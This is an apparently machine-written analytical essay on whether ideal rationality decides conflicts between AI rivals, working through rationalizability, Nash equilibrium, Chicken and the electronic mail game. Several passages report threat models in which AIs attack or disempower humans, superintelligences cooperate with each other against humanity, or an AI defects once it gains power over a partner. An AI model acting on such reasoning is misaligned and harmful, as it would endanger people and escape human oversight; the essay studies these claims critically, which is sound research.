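# Does superhuman rationality in rival agents determine how strategic conflicts resolve?

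## What does it mean to call an AI rival ideally rational?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern laid its foundations in a 1944 book, and researchers have since applied it to elections, wage bargaining, arms races and war. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now use it to forecast how very capable AI systems would deal with each other and with people if their goals clashed.

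Many of these forecasts start from the premise that advanced AIs will be far more rational than any general or head of state, so we can work out what they will do without studying human wars. Some writers conclude that rational AIs would never fight, others that humans and AIs will attack each other even though both lose by it, and others that AIs will ally with one another and leave humans out. We need a definition of "rational" to tell how much of each conclusion follows from rationality and how much from further assumptions about what the rivals want, believe and can promise. Game theorists use the word more narrowly than most people do.

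### Players, strategies and payoffs

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies open to each of them, and payoffs. The players are the decision-makers, such as two hunters, two states, or an AI company and its AI. A strategy is a complete plan. For a player who moves only once, it is just that move, while a chess player's strategy must include a reply to every position that might come up. A payoff (or utility) is a number for how much a player values an outcome, and the outcome depends on everyone's strategies together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives a very small example. Ann picks up or down while Bob picks left or right. Both get 1 if they pick up and left, or down and right, and 0 otherwise. Ann cannot put a value on "up" until she has some idea of what Bob will do.

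Payoffs can stand for anything a player might want. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this point about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two prisoners can betray each other. Rewriting the story so that each prisoner sees betrayal as the altruistic choice would not change the mathematics. An AI that cares only about making paperclips can be exactly as rational as a doctor who cares only about her patients, so one cannot infer from an AI's rationality whether it is friendly or hostile.

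The utility numbers also don't compare one player's satisfaction with another's. If a dispute ends with 80 for one AI and 20 for its rival, it does not follow that the first is four times as satisfied as the second. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* notes that the standard theory does not use such comparisons.

### Beliefs and best responses

A player is rational, in the standard sense, if it chooses whatever maximizes its expected utility given its beliefs. A strategy's expected utility is the sum of the payoffs of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability the player assigns to that outcome. A best response is a strategy whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any other strategy, given what the player believes the other players will do.

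In the Stag Hunt, for example, two hunters set out after a stag, which they can only catch together, and lose sight of each other. Each can keep hunting the stag or settle for a hare, which one hunter can catch alone. In this table and the later ones, each cell lists the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

| Stag Hunt | Hunt stag | Hunt hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
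| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A hunter who is 80 percent sure that the other will stay with the stag expects 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 from hunting stag too. The hare would give her a certain 3, so she hunts stag. If she is only 60 percent sure, she expects 2.4 from the stag and takes the hare. At 75 percent, the two options are worth the same to her. Two hunters with the same tastes can do opposite things, without either making a mistake, because they expect different things of each other.

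In the Stag Hunt, a hunter should go for the stag only if she is confident enough that the other hunter will too, and how confident she must be depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several payoff tables with the same ranking of outcomes. In one, a shared stag is worth 2, a hare 1 and a fruitless hunt 0, so just over 50 percent confidence is enough. In another, the values are 100, 99 and 1, and she would need to be about 99 percent confident. The encyclopedia treats these as a single game, which is reasonable if only the ranking matters, but they are quite different for a player who is unsure what the other will do.

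### Equilibrium, dominance and efficiency

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each of which is a best response to what the other players actually do. A best response on its own only has to fit what a player believes the others will do. The Stag Hunt has one equilibrium in which both hunt stag (a hunter who switched would drop from 4 to 3) and another in which both hunt hare (a hunter who switched would drop from 3 to 0). Equilibrium selection is the problem of determining which of several equilibria the players will reach.

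Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium. Economists call an outcome Pareto-efficient if no change would benefit one party without harming another. When each hunter catches a hare, the outcome is inefficient because both would gain from sharing a stag, but neither can bring about that improvement alone.

Players can also leave their move to chance. In matching pennies, two people each show a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. A player whose choice can be predicted will lose to an opponent who predicts it, and in the only equilibrium each player shows heads with probability one half. Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if random choices like these count as strategies. The Stag Hunt has two equilibria without randomness and a third in which both hunters randomize.

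Beliefs matter much less in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a shorter sentence for informing on the other. Keeping silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and informing counts as defecting.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 4 instead of 3. If the other player defects, it yields 1 instead of 0. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, and a player can see this without any opinion about the other player. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It is also the only outcome that is not Pareto-efficient, since both players would rather have 3 than 1.

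In the law-review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use a payoff table with the same ordering for humans and AIs. A side gets 5,000 if it attacks while the other stays peaceful, 3,000 if both stay peaceful, 1,000 if both attack, and 0 if it stays peaceful while the other attacks. They say the exact numbers do not matter, which is right for a dominance argument because it does not use probabilities. They also acknowledge that one could model the same situation as an assurance game (also called a Stag Hunt) or as a game of Chicken. Which table fits depends on technology, law and what each side wants, not on how rational the players are.

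The game of Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses face. Suppose two AIs dispute a block of computing power. Each can yield or insist on most of it, and if both insist, they fight and destroy the computing power.

| Chicken | Yield | Insist |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| **Insist** | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

An AI does better by insisting if it expects its rival to yield (80 instead of 50), and by yielding if it expects its rival to insist (20 instead of 0). Insisting is the best response when the chance that the rival will insist is below the break-even point of 60 percent. Leaving lotteries aside, there are two equilibria. In each, one AI insists and the other yields, and each AI prefers the equilibrium in which it insists.

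The three outcomes without a fight are all Pareto-efficient, since moving from any one to another makes someone worse off. When the parties prefer different Pareto-efficient outcomes, as they do in Chicken, they have a bargaining problem. The hunters don't have a bargaining problem, because they agree on the best outcome and lack only confidence in each other. A fight in Chicken is a costly conflict, meaning an outcome that every party likes less than some other available one.

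### Common knowledge

A player's beliefs about a rival usually depend on what the player thinks the rival believes, and so on upwards. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is a much stronger condition than everyone knowing the fact. Suppose each hunter finds the stag's tracks alone. Both then know that a stag is near, but neither knows that the other knows, so either might settle for a hare. If they find the tracks side by side, each sees the other looking, and it becomes common knowledge that a stag is near.

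Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) describes a more exotic case, in which two players sit in separate rooms, each with a perfect simulation of the other's brain. Each can use the simulation to observe whatever the other works out, and can also see that the other expects to be observed. Alexander spells out the first few steps of this chain of knowledge ("They know you know this").

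Game theorists often assume that the players' rationality is common knowledge. Roughly speaking, they call a strategy rationalizable if a rational player could choose it under that assumption.

### Three meanings of superhuman rationality

When someone describes a future AI as superhumanly rational, they may mean that it maximizes expected utility without error, that it knows more facts than people do, or that it correctly predicts what the other side will do. An AI could have one of these abilities without the others. The standard definition of rationality includes only error-free maximization.

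People fall short of that definition all the time. They misjudge odds, lose their tempers and pick options that they themselves believe to be worse. An AI that never did any of this would be ideally rational in the game theorist's sense even if many of its beliefs were false. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, denies that dealing with other agents calls for any special kind of rationality. On his view their acts are, like chance events and natural disasters, facts about an uncertain world, and one weighs them by their probability like any others. (There is a live dispute over how to compute expected utility when one's own choice is evidence about what a similar agent will choose. A rule for doing the computation is called a decision theory, and the bare definition of rationality is compatible with more than one.)

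The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rational agent as one who asks what to do in response to others, given that those others have beliefs about what the agent will do. Despite an apparent disagreement, this account fits reasonably well with Stalnaker's if thinking through an opponent's reasoning is a way of forming a belief. Rationality in the narrow sense then governs what the agent does with that belief, which may still be wrong.

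The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes uncertainty about the structure of a game (who is playing, what they can do, what the payoffs are) from strategic uncertainty about what the others will choose. An AI that knew everything about its rival's weapons, supplies and goals could fill in every payoff in the Chicken table and still not know whether the rival will insist. An AI can also be rational while ignorant of the facts. If it overestimates its own strength because someone has fed it doctored data, acting optimally on that estimate is still rational.

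The encyclopedia also cites a 1982 remark by Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey about games that people play only once. In such a game, the only opinion that matters for a player's choice is the one about the opponent's behaviour, because the player can incorporate all the others into it. If so, better information improves the player's decision only as far as it improves, or at least changes, that forecast.

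Writers on AI conflict often have prediction in mind when they call an AI rival ideally rational. Salib and Goldstein define strategic reasoning as the ability to anticipate other agents' decisions and plan around them. As evidence that AI systems already have part of this ability, they point to tests of "theory of mind", the understanding of other agents' beliefs and goals. In a typical test, Maxi puts his chocolate in a green cabinet and leaves, someone moves it to a blue one, and the question is where Maxi thinks it is. A 2024 study they cite found that GPT-4 performed at or above human level on most such tasks, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. But Maxi is easy to predict, because his belief is fixed and he is not trying to guess what the person answering the question will do. Two AIs in a dispute would each have to forecast a rival that is forecasting them, and when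 one gets better at forecasting, its rival may have improved just as much.

In Chicken, an agent can choose well while predicting badly. Suppose each AI is 90 percent confident that the other will yield. Insisting then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 80 = 72, and yielding has 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 = 47. Both therefore insist and get nothing, though neither has miscalculated. Their choices were right ex ante, given what they believed when choosing, but bad ex post, given what happened. A faster or more careful maximizer with the same beliefs would have done the same. A better forecast would have helped, but the claim that ideally rational rivals must forecast each other accurately needs a separate argument.

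### Five claims about rational rivals

The following claims all give rationality, or something close to it, a large part in settling how a conflict goes.

- Rational agents never fight, because fighting is wasteful: Slate Star Codex, in a post written for April Fools' Day and openly speculative, suggests that two superintelligences might both know in advance who would win a war, which would make the war redundant, and that they could merge into one AI with a mixture of their goals instead.
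- Humans and AIs are trapped into attacking each other: Salib and Goldstein argue that under present law the two sides will probably face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the dominant strategy of each is to disempower or destroy the other for good.
- Superintelligences will cooperate with each other but not with humanity: Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, calls this the "natural and obvious equilibrium" of a world with 20 superintelligences that have different goals.
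- Agents who reason alike will cooperate: the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held in 1985 that truly rational thinkers "will think in the same tracks", so that if logic leads one of them to cooperate it leads the others there too.
- Cooperation collapses once its end is foreseen: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies argues that in a series of Prisoner's Dilemmas of known length it pays to defect in the last round, when the other side can no longer retaliate, and that a party which gains enough power over its partner is in much the same position.

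## What does common knowledge of rationality rule out?

Two rivals can both be ideally rational, and have common knowledge of this, without playing a Nash equilibrium. The economist Eddie Dekel, in a discussion of papers by Kenneth Binmore and Eric van Damme, recalls that there seemed to be little awareness of this before 1984. That year, two economists, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce, independently asked how much an outsider could infer about rivals' behaviour from common knowledge of their rationality alone.

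Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, asked what one can infer about the outcome of a game from the players' rationality and information. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, assumed that players assign probabilities to each other's choices and that it is common knowledge that everyone is rational. Both arrived at the same concept, rationalizability.

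Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, define rationalizability for two players. A strategy is justifiable if it is optimal given some belief about what the other player will do. It is rationalizable if a player can justify it with a belief that gives weight only to the other player's justifiable strategies, which the other player can justify with beliefs that give weight only to the first player's justifiable strategies, and so on without end. These beliefs don't have to be true, only consistent with common knowledge of rationality. Bernheim argues that rationality alone gives no grounds for discarding a rationalizable strategy, so ruling out more strategies requires claims about what players plausibly expect.

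### Deleting strategies round by round

An analyst can find the rationalizable strategies by repeated deletion, without tracing endless chains of belief. The first round deletes every strategy that is not a best response to any belief. Each later round does the same, but allows only beliefs about the strategies that remain. The process stops when a round deletes nothing. Bernheim proved that, under mild mathematical conditions, some strategies always survive and the survivors are exactly the rationalizable strategies.

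The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example in which Ann picks a row and Bob picks a column.

| Ann and Bob | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

Bob gets 0 from Right whatever Ann does, and Left always gives him more, so we can delete Right. Ann's only reason to choose Bottom was the 4 she would get if Bob chose Right. Without Right, Bottom gives her 0 and Top gives her at least 1, so we can delete Bottom too. We can't delete anything else, because Ann's best choice is Top against Left and Middle against Centre, and Bob's best choice is Left against Top and Centre against Middle.

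The two deletions need different assumptions. Bob avoids Right if he is rational, but Ann avoids Bottom only if she is rational and believes that Bob is too. If she thought Bob was equally likely to choose Left or Right, her expected payoff would be 2 from Bottom and only 1.5 from Top.

One can look for strict dominance instead of checking every belief. A strategy is not a best response under any belief exactly when some other strategy, possibly a random mixture, does better whatever the others do. Suppose an AI must defend two data centres and does not know which one its rival will attack. Guarding the right one is worth 10, guarding the wrong one is worth 0, and splitting the defences is worth 4 either way. Neither full defence beats splitting in both cases, but choosing between them by coin toss is worth 5 on average in both. Splitting is also not a best response under any belief, since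 guarding the likelier target is worth at least 5 on average.

### The theorem and why it holds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the main result, which some call the fundamental theorem of epistemic game theory, the study of what players believe about each other. If all players are rational and commonly believe that all are rational, each of them plays a strategy that survives the repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies. Conversely, for every surviving strategy, there are beliefs that would lead a rational player to choose it while rationality is common belief. Believing something here means assigning it probability 1, which a player can do and still be wrong, so the theorem requires slightly less than common knowledge.

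The first half follows the rounds of deletion. A rational player never chooses a strategy removed in the first round, since it is not a best response to any belief about what the others will do. If she also believes that the others are rational, she assigns no probability to the strategies they lost in that round, so her choice is a best response to those that remain and survives the second round. If she also believes that the others believe one another to be rational, her choice survives the third. Common belief in rationality extends this reasoning to every round, so her choice survives them all.

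Conversely, every strategy that survives the deletions can be played under common belief in rationality. Each survivor is a best response to some belief about the other survivors, or another round would have removed it. We can therefore define a possible player for each surviving strategy, who plays it and holds the belief that supports it, where that belief is about the other players defined this way. All these players are rational and certain of meeting only rational players, who are themselves certain of this, and so on, so rationality is common belief among them.

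The theorem therefore describes what rationality permits if we know nothing else about the players' beliefs. Ann and Bob may well know more. Their history, rather than their rationality, may make each certain that they will play Top and Left, and then they will play those rather than Middle and Centre.

With three or more players, we also have to decide whether a player may think that the others' choices are correlated. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Ann goes up or down, Bob goes left or right, and Charles chooses among three bets. The first pays him 3 if Ann goes up, and the second pays him 3 if she goes down. The third pays him 2 if Ann and Bob match, meaning up with left or down with right. If Charles is sure that they will match and thinks the two ways equally likely, the third bet is worth 2 to him and the others are worth 1.5 each. If he treats their choices as independent,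 the third bet is never best. If he thinks Ann will go up with probability *a*, where *a* is at least one half, the first bet is worth 3*a*, while the chance of a match is at most *a*, so the third is worth at most 2*a*.

Bernheim allowed only independent beliefs, on the grounds that players who choose separately cannot affect each other. With three or more players his procedure can therefore delete more than strict dominance does. That restriction looks too strong if correlation can come from a common cause. Charles might think that Ann and Bob learned the game from the same teacher, or that two AIs had much the same training, without supposing that either influences the other. The theorem as stated above allows such beliefs. It doesn't require the players to start from the same probabilities either, as Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge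 of Rationality*, point out. (With only two players, the question about correlation does not arise.)

### One deletion, endless deletions, no deletions

How much the theorem tells us about a conflict depends on the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is strictly dominated, so the first round of deletion removes it for both players and leaves only mutual defection. A player who could think much faster would have nothing more to work out. This assumes that players do not treat their own choice as evidence about the other's. So when Salib and Goldstein predict that humans and AIs would attack each other, they need to assume very little about how rational either side is. They do need their payoff table, because if the payoffs were those of a Stag Hunt, the same procedure would delete nothing.

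Deeper reasoning does matter in a game where two players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and each earns more the closer her number is to two thirds of the other's. The other's number is at most 100, so the target is at most 66.7. Any higher pick is further from every possible target than 66.7 is, so the first round of reasoning rules it out. Since the other player won't go above 66.7 either, the second round lowers the ceiling to 44.4, and the third lowers it to 29.6. After *k* rounds the ceiling is 100(2/3)^*k*. It is still above 13 after five rounds and drops below 1 after twelve, and only 0 survives every round.

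Each round requires another layer of belief in the other player's rationality. Bernheim proved that, under his mathematical conditions, players who check enough layers will end up as close as you like to a fully rationalizable strategy, but he doubted that people check that many. A sufficiently powerful AI might, but it should still pick 0 only if it believes its opponent will too. If it expects its opponent to pick 30, as a person might, its best response is 20.

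Even common knowledge of rationality may not rule out a choice that looks absurd. Bernheim credits Mark Machina with a game in which two players each name a positive whole number and the lower number wins. Naming 1 never loses, yet 50 is rationalizable. A player who is certain that her opponent will say 51 expects to win with 50, so no other number seems better to her. The opponent might say 51 because he expects 52, and so on. Bernheim considers such certainty implausible but not irrational.

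In Chicken, iterated deletion eliminates neither strategy, because each is the best response to the other. All four outcomes are therefore consistent with common knowledge of rationality, including the one in which both sides fight.

The kind of misplaced confidence described earlier is enough to cause the fight. If each AI puts the chance that the other will insist at 0.3, half the break-even point, it expects a payoff of 56 from insisting and 41 from yielding, so both insist.

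Such beliefs can withstand careful thought. Suppose each AI may be either bold or cautious. A bold AI thinks there is a 0.3 chance that its rival is bold, so it insists. A cautious AI puts that chance at 0.9, which makes yielding worth 23 and insisting worth 8, so it yields. Every AI chooses its best response and knows that its rival will too, and all of this can be common knowledge, yet two bold AIs will still fight.

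The AIs can also be well calibrated and still fight. Suppose there are 160 disputes, of which 27 are between two bold AIs, 126 between a bold one and a cautious one, and 7 between two cautious ones. A bold AI then meets another bold one exactly 30 percent of the time, and a cautious AI meets a bold one 90 percent of the time. The AIs' probabilities are as accurate as they can be for an AI that knows only its own type, but the AIs still fight in about one dispute in six.

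So common knowledge of rationality does not imply that rational agents never fight. More intelligence, in the sense of more rounds of deletion, would not help these AIs, because there are no strategies to delete. Learning whether the rival is bold would help, but that requires evidence. If giving way to an insistent rival were worth –5 instead of 20, however, Chicken would become a Prisoner's Dilemma and yielding would be deleted in the first round.

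What a player expects of a rival often depends on their backgrounds. Bernheim borrows an example from Thomas Schelling, in which two people have to meet in New York City without having agreed on a place. Two locals will generally go to Grand Central Station and two tourists to the Empire State Building. If a local has to meet a tourist, and each knows the other's background, there is no obvious place to go. Bernheim likewise calls the question of whether a rival will make the conventional choice or try to outguess you "one of psychology, not rationality". For AIs, the counterpart of psychology would presumably include how their developers trained them and what they have seen of each other.

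### Doubts many layers up

So far, the payoffs have also been common knowledge. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) showed that the outcome can be very different if the players know the payoffs, and know that the others know them, but this chain of knowledge stops after a large, finite number of layers.

This version uses the numbers in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007). Two allies must each decide whether to attack an enemy. If the enemy is weak, each ally gains 0.4 from a joint attack, while an ally who attacks alone loses 0.6. If the enemy is strong, each ally loses 0.4 in a joint attack, and an ally who attacks alone loses 1.4. Staying put is always worth 0. Against a weak enemy, an ally should attack only if she is at least 60 percent sure that the other will. If it were common knowledge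 that the enemy is weak, this would be a Stag Hunt in which attacking and staying put are both rationalizable.

The enemy is equally likely to be weak or strong, and only the first ally can see which. If the enemy is weak, the first ally's computer automatically sends a message to the second ally's computer. Each computer then automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, until one is lost. Each message has a one-half chance of getting lost.

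If the enemy is strong, the first ally stays put. If the second ally has received no message, either the enemy is strong, which had a probability of one half, or it is weak and the first message got lost, which had a probability of one quarter. He should therefore be two-thirds sure that the enemy is strong and that his partner is staying put, so he stays put as well.

The first ally may also see that the enemy is weak but get no reply. Either her message got lost, or it arrived and the reply got lost. The first possibility is twice as likely as the second, so there is a two-thirds chance that her partner has received nothing, and we have just seen that he won't attack in that case. She can be at most one-third sure of his help, and she needs to be 60 percent sure, so she stays put even though she knows that the enemy is weak.

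The second ally faces the same problem if he has received one message and had no answer to his confirmation. His confirmation most likely got lost, which would leave the first ally without a reply. The same argument applies to any number of messages. After a hundred, both allies know that the enemy is weak, know that the other knows, and so on for about a hundred layers, but neither can rationally attack.

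A more reliable connection doesn't solve the problem. Even if only one message in a million gets lost, an ally whose last message went unanswered must think it slightly more likely that her message got lost than that the answer did, because an answer could get lost only if her message arrived. Her confidence in a joint attack therefore stays below one half.

This argument needs about as many layers of belief in each other's rationality as there have been messages. If two allies held only ten layers of that belief, both could attack after a hundred messages, each expecting the other to attack, and each would gain 0.4. Unlimited common knowledge of rationality makes both worse off here.

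Weinstein and Yildiz also reverse the example by replacing the strong enemy with one so feeble that an ally does better to attack even alone. The first ally now attacks when the enemy is feeble, and by the same message-by-message reasoning, both allies must attack at every later stage too. Two pairs of allies can therefore each face the ordinary weak enemy and agree with the other pair on a hundred layers of beliefs about it. Yet one pair must attack and the other must not, because of a possibility that all four allies know to be false.

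Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem generalizes this. If a game has several rationalizable outcomes, a slight change in the players' beliefs can make any one of them the only rationalizable outcome. A change is slight if it leaves the first *k* layers of belief almost the same, where *k* can be as large as one likes. The chosen outcome then remains the only rationalizable one under any further change that is small enough.

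We can apply the idea of their proof to Chicken. Imagine a fanatical AI that would rather fight than yield, and therefore always insists. An AI with the ordinary payoffs that is certain it faces a fanatic must yield. Call this the first rung of a ladder. An AI on the second rung is certain that its rival is on the first, so it must insist. An AI on the third rung is certain that its rival is on the second, so it must yield, and so on. Suppose two AIs are both on the thousandth rung. Both have ordinary payoffs, both are certain that the other does, and so on for nearly a thousand layers. Insisting is the only rationalizable choice for each, so they fight. If both had been one rung higher, both would have yielded.

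These AIs are wrong about each other's rung, but the theorem doesn't require such mistakes. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that it holds even if everyone's beliefs come from the same starting probabilities. Their proof assumes what they call richness, meaning that for every strategy, some possible payoffs would make it strictly dominant. In Chicken, an AI that would always insist and an AI that would always yield must both be conceivable. The ladder has no bottom rung if it is common knowledge that there are no fanatics.

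The theorem limits how well an outsider can predict a conflict. Game theorists have proposed many refinements, which are criteria for judging some equilibria more reasonable than others. But Weinstein and Yildiz show that if a forecaster knows only finitely many layers of the players' beliefs, even very accurately, no refinement supports a prediction that is safe against small errors about those beliefs unless rationalizability already supports it.

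Penta (2013) objects in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* that the richness assumption essentially drops all common knowledge about payoffs, which makes the test more demanding than necessary in many settings. For example, two companies in a price war may not know each other's costs, but both can take it for granted that neither wants to go bankrupt.

The strange beliefs may also be very improbable. In the electronic mail game, the chance that twenty messages in a row get through is about one in a million. Weinstein and Yildiz accept that a forecaster who knows how such a situation arose can use probabilities like this to set the odd cases aside and make sharper predictions. Their theorem is meant for situations with no known starting point, where the players' beliefs are taken as given. They also warn that their technical sense of "close" does not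 measure how often the odd cases occur. Kajii and Morris had earlier counted two situations as close only if their starting probabilities are close. By that standard there is still a situation near the allies' game in which they must stay put, but none in which they must attack.

In a later paper, *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz get a similar result for repeated games while relaxing fewer assumptions. Even if the players believe that the basic payoffs of the repeated game and the rate at which players discount the future are common knowledge, small changes in belief can make almost any division of the gains the only rationalizable one, provided that it is feasible and gives each player at least what she could secure on her own. Penta's objection therefore has less force for rivals who interact repeatedly than for those who meet once.

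I think the objections are strongest against treating a doubt a thousand layers up as a likely cause of war. But they don't predict how Chicken ends. If we rule out fanatics and every remote doubt about them, we are left with the ordinary game, where two rational AIs may share the computing power, fight over it, or let either one take most of it.

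## Would ideally rational rivals reach a Nash equilibrium?

Forecasts of what rational players will do often go beyond rationalizability and assume a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. If AIs always reached a settled equilibrium of this kind, two of them would never each wrongly expect the other to yield and end up fighting over computing power. But reaching one requires correct expectations of each other, which common knowledge of rationality does not guarantee.

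### What the players would have to know

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) looked for the least that players need to know to reach a Nash equilibrium. They begin by showing that if every player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, because a rational player picks a best response to choices she knows. She doesn't need to know whether the others are rational, so common knowledge of rationality is not necessary for a Nash equilibrium. It is not sufficient either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the opposite view as a common misconception.

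Players who choose at the same time usually don't know each other's choices. What they have are conjectures, which are probabilities for what the others will do. Aumann and Brandenburger proved that two players' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows

- both players' payoffs,
- that both players are rational, and
- both players' conjectures.

This is mutual knowledge, which is weaker than common knowledge because neither player has to know that the other knows these things. (Knowing something here means assigning it probability 1.) The difference shrinks if the payoffs are common knowledge. *Epistemic conditions for Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and common knowledge of rationality* (Polak, 1997) showed that the same conditions then imply common knowledge of rationality too.

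To prove this, suppose AI A thinks that AI B might insist. A knows B's payoffs, that B is rational, and what B expects A to do. Insisting must therefore be a best response to what B expects, or A would not consider it possible. The same holds for every other choice that A thinks B might make, and for every choice that B thinks A might make. If we treat each AI's conjecture about the other as the other's randomized strategy, the two strategies are best responses to each other.

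The hardest condition to meet is that each agent knows the other's conjecture. The two AIs both insisted because each put the chance of the other insisting at 0.3, even though their payoffs and rationality were common knowledge. If A had known that B's estimate was 0.3, A would have worked out that B was going to insist and could not have kept its own estimate at 0.3.

Aumann and Brandenburger give an example of how someone might come to know another's conjecture. A woman buying a car knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain and knows what they show, so she knows what he expects of her. They don't want to make too much of this example. Two AIs might similarly have read the same records of past disputes. But an AI may have private reasons for its forecast, and it may even prefer not to learn what its rival has committed to.

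With three or more players, the conditions are stricter. Payoffs and rationality must still be mutual knowledge, but the conjectures must be common knowledge. The players must also have a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. All the players then have the same conjecture about any given player, and these conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

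One of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples shows why the common prior matters. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while Matt chooses between two bets. One pays him 3 if the coins match and 0 if they don't, and the other always pays him 2. In equilibrium the coins match half the time, so the first bet is worth 1.5 and Matt takes the sure 2. But suppose Matt thinks that each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails but that the two will match three times out of four. The first bet is then worth 2.25 to him, so he takes it. Without a common prior, this can happen even if everyone's payoffs, rationality and conjectures are common knowledge. The survey chapter *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* questions common priors and finds this way of justifying Nash equilibrium unsatisfactory.

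### Chicken has an equilibrium with fighting in it

Even if two AIs meet all of these conditions, they may still fight. Besides the two equilibria in which one AI insists and the other yields, Chicken has a third in which both randomize. If each AI insists with the break-even probability of 0.6, yielding is worth 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 32 and insisting is worth 0.4 × 80 = 32, so neither can do better by changing its strategy.

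In this equilibrium, both AIs insist, and so fight, 36 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6). One of them gets most of the computing power 48 percent of the time, and they share it only 16 percent of the time. Each expects a payoff of 32, although sharing would give each 50. Fights would be rarer if they were more destructive. If a fight were worth –100 to each AI instead of 0, each would insist with probability 0.2, and they would fight 4 percent of the time.

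Aumann and Brandenburger don't think that players have to randomize, so an AI need not leave a decision about war to chance. On their reading, the AI chooses for definite reasons, and 0.6 is the probability its rival gives to the AI insisting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces one version of this idea to a 1973 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If each AI's payoffs vary slightly from one occasion to the next in ways that only it can see, it can have a definite reason to insist about 60 percent of the time, but its rival can't tell when.

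On this reading, the AIs' conjectures are in equilibrium, but their actions need not be. Suppose each AI is 60 percent sure that the other will insist, and each knows this about the other. Insisting and yielding then have the same expected payoff, so both AIs may rationally insist, which leads to a fight. That pair of choices is not a Nash equilibrium, since either AI would have done better by yielding.

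### Working out what a rational rival must do

A very capable AI could try to predict what a rational rival will do by asking what a rational agent would do in the rival's place, but it may expect the wrong strategy if the rival has several reasonable ones. Pearce objected that this method assumes there is only one rational thing to do, which the definition of rationality doesn't guarantee.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri raised a related objection in 1995, arguing that in some games players can't infer what their opponents will do even if they have common knowledge of each other's rationality. One could also assume that the players' beliefs about each other's strategies are common knowledge, but she found this implausible, and it would not make their expectations correct if the beliefs were inconsistent to begin with.

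Introspection does lead to a Nash equilibrium when repeated deletion leaves each player with a single strategy, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma or the game of guessing two thirds of the other player's number. It would also do so if every game had exactly one rational choice for each player and everyone knew what it was. Those choices would have to form a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise some player would know what the others would do and could gain by choosing differently.

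But in Chicken the two AIs are in identical positions, so a rule that picks the single rational choice from the payoffs alone must give both the same advice. That advice must be to insist with probability 0.6, because an AI that knows its rival will insist should yield, and one that knows its rival will yield should insist. Yet an AI that expects its rival to follow this advice does just as well by insisting for certain, so it has no positive reason to follow the advice itself. Under the assumption that there is always one rational choice, the two AIs fight 36 percent of the time.

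Rational players might not even want to be in equilibrium. Bernheim describes a game with four strategies per player and one equilibrium, which is worth 3 to each. If both players instead try to outguess each other using two of their other strategies, each gets 3.5 on average, provided they are equally good at guessing. All of these strategies are rationalizable.

An AI might still be very good at predicting an exact copy of itself by introspection. This would rely on the two being similar, which is a much stronger assumption than both being rational.

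### Learning from repeated play

Rivals who meet repeatedly can learn from experience what to expect of each other. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied rational players who repeat a game forever, see all of each other's moves and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They proved that play eventually comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth". Roughly, this means each player gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using. The players don't have to know each other's payoffs, or even believe that the others are rational.

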